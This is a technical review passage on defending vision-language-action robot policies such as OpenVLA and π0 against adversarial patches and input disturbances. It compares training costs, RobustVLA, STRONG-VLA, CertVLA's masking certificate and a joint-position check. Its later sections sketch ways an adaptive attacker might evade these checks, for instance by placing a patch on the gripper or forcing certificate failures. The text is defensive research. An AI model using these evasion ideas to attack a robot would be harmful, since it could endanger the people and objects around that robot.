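A hardened encoder can't correct a misleading instruction or a motor that overshoots. A defender can address such problems by training the whole policy, or by leaving the policy unchanged and adding a check around it. The usual objection to training the whole policy is that it takes more memory and computation, since OpenVLA has 7.5 billion parameters and its encoder has only 0.6 billion. The savings from training just the encoder depend on whether memory or computation is the limit.

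### What encoder-only training saves

The estimates below assume the widely used Adam optimiser with mixed-precision arithmetic. Each trained parameter then needs about 16 bytes of memory: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a more precise copy of the weight and 8 for two running averages. A frozen parameter needs only 2 bytes, for its weight.

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a cheaper way to train a whole policy. It freezes each weight matrix $W$ and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $C$, whose product is added to it:

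$$W' = W + BC$$

A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million weights, while $B$ and $C$ at rank 32 have 262,144 together. Judging by OpenVLA's layer sizes, adapting the whole model this way means training about 110 million parameters, fewer than the encoder has.

A forward pass through a network counts here as one unit of computation per billion parameters. Sending gradients back to the network's input takes the same amount, as does computing gradients for weights that are being trained. One SARF update therefore takes 23.1 units before any search for a patch: 7.5 for the frozen copy's forward pass, 7.5 for the trained copy's, 6.9 for sending gradients back through the frozen backbone and 1.2 for the encoder. Each step of a patch search through the whole policy adds 15 units.

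The table converts these units into forward passes of the whole policy per training image. All its figures are estimates, and the memory figures exclude the intermediate results that a network stores during a pass.

| Method | Trained parameters | Memory for trained weights | Memory with frozen weights | Passes, 1 attack step per update | Passes, 10 attack steps per update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
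| EDPA-AF | 0.6 billion | 9.6 GB | 11 GB | 0.7 | 2.2 |
| SARF | 0.6 billion | 9.6 GB | 25 GB | 5.1 | 23.1 |
| LoRA on the whole policy | 0.11 billion | 1.8 GB | 17 GB | 4.0 | 22.0 |
| Full adversarial training | 7.5 billion | 120 GB | 120 GB | 5.0 | 23.0 |

SARF needs far less optimiser memory than full training but saves no backbone computation. Gradients from its attention loss still pass through the backbone, and the frozen copy adds a forward pass that cancels the saving from not updating the backbone. This comparison assumes that the loss uses attention from the backbone's last layers and that the trainer searches for patches through the whole policy. With ready-made patches, SARF would need 3.1 passes and full training 3.0, so SARF would still save no backbone computation.

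EDPA-AF saves computation because both its attack and its loss stop at the encoder's output. But even full adversarial training looks feasible for a laboratory that can already fine-tune these policies. Suppose each method trains for 50,000 updates of 16 images on a data-centre GPU that sustains 120 trillion operations per second. EDPA-AF would then take about 5 GPU-hours, SARF with one attack step per update about 36, and full adversarial training with ten attack steps per update about 164. By comparison, OpenVLA's original training took 21,504 GPU-hours (64 GPUs for 14 days). Memory may be the harder limit for a smaller team, but LoRA mostly removes it.

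### RobustVLA and seventeen kinds of disturbance

Training more of the policy is worthwhile only if it protects against more kinds of disturbance. In *On Robustness of Vision-Language-Action Model against Multi-Modal Perturbations* (2025), Guo, Wu and colleagues tested policies on LIBERO under 17 disturbances. Five altered the robot's actions, for example by adding a constant offset or sudden spikes. Six altered the camera image, and three altered the instruction. The other three altered the environment by changing the lighting, adding objects or pushing the arm.

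Their training method, RobustVLA, adds two terms to π0's usual loss $\mathcal L$. With $o$ for the images and instruction and $A$ for the demonstrated actions, it minimises

$$\mathcal L(o, A) \;+\; \max_{\|\delta\|\le 0.03}\mathcal L(o, A+\delta) \;+\; \max_{\|\eta\|_\infty\le 8/255}\mathcal L(\omega(o)+\eta,\, A)$$

In the middle term, $\delta$ is the small change to the demonstrated actions that the policy fits worst. The policy trains on the changed actions as well as the originals, which is meant to stop it from depending on one exact movement. In the last term, $\omega$ is a disturbance such as image rotation or a reworded instruction, and $\eta$ is a bounded pixel perturbation found by three gradient steps. The target action stays the same, because the task has not changed.

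RobustVLA uses one kind of disturbance $\omega$ at each training step. It picks the one with the highest value of

$$r(\omega) + \sqrt{\frac{\log n}{n_\omega}}$$

where $r(\omega)$ measures how much $\omega$ has recently raised the loss, $n$ is the number of steps so far and $n_\omega$ is how often training has used $\omega$. Harmful disturbances therefore come up more often, but the square root grows for neglected ones until they get another turn. Without this rule, the average success rate was 7.3 points lower.

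Guo and colleagues trained π0's action expert fully and the rest of the policy with LoRA, for 30,000 steps. They compared RobustVLA with BYOVLA, an earlier method that uses external models to find and paint over distracting parts of the image. These are average success rates in per cent, grouped by where the disturbance enters:

| Disturbance | π0 | π0 with BYOVLA | RobustVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions (5 kinds) | 44.5 | 43.6 | 53.3 |
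| Camera image (6) | 62.6 | 66.6 | 90.0 |
| Environment (3) | 74.8 | 75.3 | 76.9 |
| Instruction (3) | 80.9 | 81.8 | 88.5 |
| All 17 | 62.6 | 64.0 | 76.6 |

Without any disturbance, RobustVLA's wider protection lowered π0's success rate only slightly, from 96.0% to 95.5%. On OpenVLA, the same method raised the average success rate under disturbance from 34.4% to 47.6%.

Guo and colleagues conclude that actions are the most fragile part of the system. Action noise equal to 2.5% of the permitted range cut π0's success rate to 52.4%, and 5% noise made it fail completely. But the same percentage of noise isn't equally severe for images and actions. Random pixel noise partly averages out over an image, whereas action noise goes straight to the motors. Action noise is also added after the policy has chosen its movement, so the policy can at most recover afterwards.

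They also conclude that visual robustness doesn't carry over to other inputs, because BYOVLA brought no measurable gain outside the camera image. That conclusion rests on one method, which edits the image and leaves the policy's weights unchanged, so it would be surprising if it helped π0 handle motor errors. On OpenVLA, however, BYOVLA raised success from 59.1% to 69.5% with restructured sentences and from 49.3% to 62.6% with distracting prompts, although it did slightly worse with synonyms. The claim that visual defences don't help with other inputs therefore seems too strong even for BYOVLA, and nobody tested a hardened encoder.

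A version of RobustVLA trained only on disturbed inputs reached 48.5% under action noise, 4 points above the original π0. Some robustness to disturbed inputs therefore carried over to action noise when training could change the whole policy.

About 69% of RobustVLA's total gain over π0 comes from the six image disturbances, 19% from actions, 10% from instructions and 3% from the environment. An encoder-only method trained on the same image disturbances might achieve much of the image gain, though no one seems to have tried it.

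The gains were larger on a physical FR5 arm with few demonstrations. When the task was to pick up a bowl under disturbance, π0 succeeded 37.5% of the time after training on 25 demonstrations and 65.0% after 100. RobustVLA reached 92.5% and 95.0%. More data helped π0 considerably, but training against disturbances helped more. The rates are rough because each kind of disturbance had ten trials, but the gap is too wide to be chance.

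### Separating noisy and clean training

In *STRONG-VLA*, Xie, Yan and colleagues (2026) argue that training on a mix of clean and disturbed examples teaches the policy conflicting lessons, because it learns to attend to fine detail in clean images and to ignore it in noisy ones. They therefore train the policy in two stages. The first runs for 50,000 steps on increasingly severe disturbances, starting with the text and moving on to the images. The second runs for 8,000 steps on clean data at a tenth of the learning rate. For OpenVLA and OpenVLA-OFT, they use LoRA at rank 32.

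The tests covered 12 textual and 16 visual disturbances, some of them held out of training. The gains were much larger for text. On OpenVLA, average success rose by 22.6 percentage points with corrupted wording and 18.2 points with added malicious commands, but by only 5.3 points when part of the image was hidden and 1.9 points under colour changes and pixel noise. With malicious commands added to the instruction, OpenVLA-OFT's success rate rose from 1.5% to 80.8%, an improvement that no encoder-only defence could produce.

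The evidence for keeping the stages apart is weaker. These are OpenVLA's success rates in per cent:

| Training | Text, seen in training | Text, unseen | Images, seen in training | Images, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1 | 44.9 | 47.0 | 68.6 |
| Clean and disturbed data mixed | 65.6 | 52.7 | 51.1 | 67.4 |
| Disturbed data only | 60.3 | 51.3 | 45.0 | 64.8 |
| Two stages | 68.1 | 55.8 | 51.3 | 68.6 |

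Training on clean and disturbed data in separate stages beat mixing them by about 3 points on text, but made almost no difference on the images seen in training. If the two kinds of data taught the policy seriously conflicting things about vision, separating them should have helped on those images. The clean stage matters, because training on disturbed data alone left the policy worse on images than no extra training.

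Xie and colleagues also compare STRONG-VLA with RobustVLA. Their figures for RobustVLA and BYOVLA match those of Guo and colleagues to the decimal place, so they probably come from the earlier paper, and small differences mean little. The difference under heavy pixel noise is too large to dismiss. OpenVLA succeeded 60.9% of the time with RobustVLA but only 1.0% with STRONG-VLA, about the same as the original policy's 0.8%. Under the milder noise in STRONG-VLA's own tests, OpenVLA succeeded 65.0% of the time both with STRONG-VLA and without it. Training on one type of disturbance evidently gives little assurance that a policy will withstand a more severe form of it.

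### Ordinary noise and optimised attacks

Neither paper shows how a widely trained policy copes with an optimised patch. Guo and colleagues define robustness as an average over disturbances,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\omega\sim\Omega}\big[S(\pi,\omega)\big]$$

where $S$ is the success of policy $\pi$. An attacker cares about the minimum of $S$, which can be far lower. Random noise patches, for instance, do much less damage to OpenVLA than EDPA patches of the same size.

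RobustVLA's training includes worst-case searches over actions and over pixel changes of up to 8/255. But its tests use random or preset disturbances, including "adversarial prompts", which are instructions padded with distracting or misspelled words. The closest thing to an adversarial patch in STRONG-VLA's tests is a block of random noise, against which the method gained 7.5 points on OpenVLA and 1.8 on π0. Neither set of tests covers the projected light and laser interference that *Phantom Menace* (2026) studies as attacks on robot sensors.

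RobustVLA's 76.6% and SARF's average success rate of 71.4% under a re-optimised AGSD patch therefore measure different things, and they come from different policies. A robot that works in poor light among people who phrase requests in odd ways needs RobustVLA's wider training. It is unknown whether this training also protects against patches, and the small pixel changes it uses do not closely resemble a patch.

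### CertVLA's masks

A defender can cover parts of the image and see whether the robot's planned movement changes, instead of training the policy to ignore patches. *CertVLA* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a check with a mathematical guarantee. Some of these researchers also designed UPA-RFAS, the transferable patch attack.

The defender doesn't know where a patch is, so the method uses a set of square masks that leaves no patch anywhere to hide. If the masks are $M$ pixels wide and start every $s$ pixels, at least one of them completely covers any patch up to

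$$P = M - s + 1$$

pixels wide. With masks 75 pixels wide and 38 pixels apart, $P$ is 38. An image of 224 by 224 pixels then needs five positions along each side, or 25 masks.

Each time the policy has to plan a movement, the check works as follows:

1. Cover the image with one mask, $i$, and compute the policy's action, $A_i$.
2. Keep that mask in place, add each mask $j$ from the set in turn, and compute the actions $A_{ij}$.
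3. If all the $A_{ij}$ are close enough to $A_i$, certify $A_i$ and execute it. Otherwise, start again with another first mask.

One of the second masks, $j^*$, must cover the patch. With $x$ as the clean image and $x'$ as the patched one, the doubly masked images are then identical:

$$M_{j^*}(M_i(x')) = M_{j^*}(M_i(x))$$

So the policy computed at least one of the $A_{ij}$ from input containing none of the patch, and the certified action is close to that one. This holds whatever the patch looks like and however the attacker made it. If every plan in an attempt passes, the certificate covers the whole attempt, even if the patch moves.

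"Close enough" needs a definition, because robot actions are continuous and masking always changes them a little. Lu and colleagues measure how much each pair of masks normally changes the action on clean images, and call that amount $Q_{ij}$. The check then requires that

$$\frac{d(A_{ij}, A_i)}{Q_{ij}} \le \tau \quad \text{for every } j$$

where $d$ is a normalised distance between actions. They choose $\tau$ so that a new clean attempt passes with a probability of at least $1-\alpha$, and they set $\alpha$ to 0.5. The guarantee therefore allows the check to reject up to half of all clean attempts. A smaller $\alpha$ would reject fewer, but it would also raise $\tau$ and let the certified action stray further from the patch-free one.

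### What the certificate leaves open

The certificate guarantees that the robot's action is close to what the policy would do with the patch and some other parts of the image hidden, but not that this action is right. If the masks also hide the mug, the patch-free action may be useless. Lu and colleagues can guarantee task success only by assuming that every attempt whose actions stay within the tolerance succeeds. They state this assumption openly, but it is a strong one for a robot.

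The guarantee also covers only a single connected region of limited size in each camera image. A 38-pixel limit is smaller than the 50-pixel patches used in the main EDPA tests. Raising the limit while keeping the mask size fixed requires more masks, and in the tests it lowered both ordinary and certified success. A printed patch appears larger in a wrist camera's image as the arm approaches it, so it could start within the limit and later exceed it.

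The table gives average success rates on LIBERO, in per cent. "Certified" counts only successful attempts in which every plan passed the check. The texture attack changes the surface of an object in the scene.

| Policy | Patch, all successes | Patch, certified | Texture, all successes | Texture, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, fine-tuned on masked images | 94.0 | 82.5 | 70.3 | 56.3 |
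| OpenVLA-OFT | 94.0 | 94.0 | 78.0 | 76.8 |
| π0 | 83.5 | 61.8 | 84.0 | 62.5 |
| π0.5 | 90.8 | 76.5 | 94.5 | 88.5 |

These rates are high, but the 94% for OpenVLA doesn't measure the effect of masking alone, because CertVLA also changes that model's weights by fine-tuning it on masked images. This fine-tuning must have improved the policy, since ordinary OpenVLA completes only 76.5% of its tasks with no attack. The other three policies keep their original weights.

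The certified rates are also not guaranteed to hold under attack. An attacker can't obtain a false certificate, but might be able to prevent a true one by making the masked predictions disagree. The patch has no influence when the first mask covers it, so the attacker can't prevent the certificate if that mask would pass on the clean image. But calibration requires only that some first mask passes, so an attacker could put the patch where the covering mask would fail. If no mask passes, the robot executes an uncertified action.

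The 94% certified rate for OpenVLA-OFT is also puzzling because a threshold set with $\alpha$ at 0.5 should pass only about half of new clean attempts if these resemble the calibration attempts. The test attempts probably differed in some way, perhaps because executing masked predictions leads the robot along different paths. Such a difference would affect the guarantee for clean attempts but not the argument about hiding the patch.

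On a physical Piper arm, π0.5 succeeded in 9 of 10 trials without a patch, 4 with a patch, and 6 with both a patch and the defence. Only 3 of those 6 had a certificate. The defence recovered 40% of the lost success, but a difference of two trials is very weak evidence.

Computation is the practical obstacle. Even when the first mask passes, a set of 25 masks needs 27 runs of the policy for each plan: one without a mask, one with the first mask and 25 with a second mask. The worst case is 651 runs, and some tests used 64 masks, which need between 66 and 4,161. At OpenVLA's usual six predictions a second, 27 runs in sequence take 4.5 seconds for one small movement. Running them in parallel would shorten the wait but not reduce the total computation. Policies that plan several movements at once would need the check less often.

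### Checking the image against the joints

Wang, Li and Xu found that many patches resemble a second arm or hide the real one. They use the robot's measured joint positions, which a patch can't alter, to test whether the encoder has located the robot correctly.

The joint positions, the shape of the robot and the camera's known position determine which image regions should show the gripper and wrist. The defence then estimates where the encoder's features place them. It uses 1,000 clean images per LIBERO suite to learn the usual spread of features for robot regions and for background regions, and scores each region of a new image by which group it fits better. The scores become weights $p_k$ that add up to 1, and the mismatch is

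$$D = \sqrt{\sum_k p_k\, d_k^2}$$

where $d_k$ is the distance from region $k$ to the nearest region that should contain the robot. On a clean image, nearly all the weight lies on the real gripper and $D$ is close to zero. If a patch 100 pixels away takes a quarter of the weight, $D$ rises to 50.

When $D$ exceeds a threshold, the defence uses gradients to find the regions outside the robot that contribute most to the mismatch. It then blocks the encoder's attention to them one at a time until $D$ falls below the threshold or it reaches a limit. The policy's weights stay the same, and the method needs no examples of attacks.

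With a threshold chosen from clean images and random noise patches, the check caught 97.8% of attacked images on OpenVLA and 93.8% on π0. False alarms occurred on 1.7% and 0.9% of clean images. The table shows average success rates in per cent over the four suites:

| Policy and attack | Without the defence | With the defence | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, no attack | 68.0 | 68.0 | – |
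| OpenVLA, EDPA | 0.3 | 62.0 | 91% |
| OpenVLA, UADA | 0.0 | 64.3 | 94% |
| OpenVLA, second arm in the image | 4.0 | 60.3 | 88% |
| π0, no attack | 92.0 | 91.8 | – |
| π0, VLA-Hijack | 21.3 | 89.3 | 96% |
| π0, second arm in the image | 45.3 | 83.0 | 81% |

The result for a second arm is the most interesting, because an encoder that represents such an arm faithfully is working correctly. Methods that look for strange textures or unusual features mostly missed the second arm. The policy can use its joint sensors to identify which arm is its own, which training on images of this kind cannot establish directly.

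On a WidowX arm putting a toy duck in a bowl, OpenVLA succeeded in 19 of 20 trials without a patch, 5 with a printed UPA patch, and 16 with both the patch and the defence. The defence therefore recovered 79% of the lost successes, though 20 trials leave a wide margin of error.

The check takes much less computation than CertVLA's. On a clean image, it reuses features that the encoder has already computed and adds a little geometry. After an alarm, it computes gradients for 16 noisy copies of the image and runs the encoder again for each region it blocks. With 25 blocked regions, this adds roughly as much computation per step as five runs of OpenVLA, counted as in the cost table. The robot would therefore slow down while a patch is in view.

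### Attackers who know about the check

The results in the table come from fixed attacks, with patches that Wang, Li and Xu made on the Spatial suite. They then tested an adaptive attacker by adding the mismatch $D$ to UADA's loss, to find a patch that would both disrupt the robot's actions and avoid detection. The patch still disrupted the actions but was detected when $D$ had little weight, and increasing the weight let it escape detection but left it with about as much effect as random noise.

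This is encouraging, though it covers only UADA on OpenVLA and one suite. An attacker could target the object instead of the robot, for instance by making a bowl look like a plate. The encoder would still locate the gripper correctly, and $D$ would stay low. Wang, Li and Xu acknowledge they can't defend against such attacks, but expect them to transfer less well between tasks.

Two other weaknesses seem worth testing. The defence never blocks regions where the robot should be, so a patch stuck to the gripper might escape both detection and removal. An attacker might also design a pattern that sets off the alarm and makes the defence block the mug.

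The method also depends on an accurate camera position. Turning the camera by five degrees produces a clear mismatch even without an attack. This helps detect a bumped camera, but the defence may block clean parts of the image until the camera is recalibrated.

### Putting the defences together

A hardened encoder and a joint check could complement each other. The encoder would reduce the damage from patches that make the robot misidentify objects, and the joint check would catch patches that look like a second arm. Because the check depends on the encoder's features, the defender would have to relearn the spread of robot features after hardening. Hardening might weaken the check's warning signal, but only by making the patch look less like a robot, which is what the defender wants.

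CertVLA might also benefit from an encoder trained to give similar features when something covers part of the scene. The policy's actions should then be more consistent under different masks, so CertVLA could certify more attempts. The need to fine-tune OpenVLA on masked images suggests that this consistency matters.

These ideas are untested. Wang, Li and Xu discuss both SARF and CertVLA but don't combine their method with either or compare the results, and Lu and colleagues don't test with a hardened encoder. The published results aren't comparable enough to show which defence is best. The joint check recovers 91% of OpenVLA's lost success under EDPA and SARF recovers about 95%, but the clean success rates were 68.0% and 76.8% respectively, and the joint check was tested against patches made on a single suite. A fair comparison would use the same checkpoints and patch sizes, let the attacker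 optimise against each defence, and report how long the robot takes to choose each movement.
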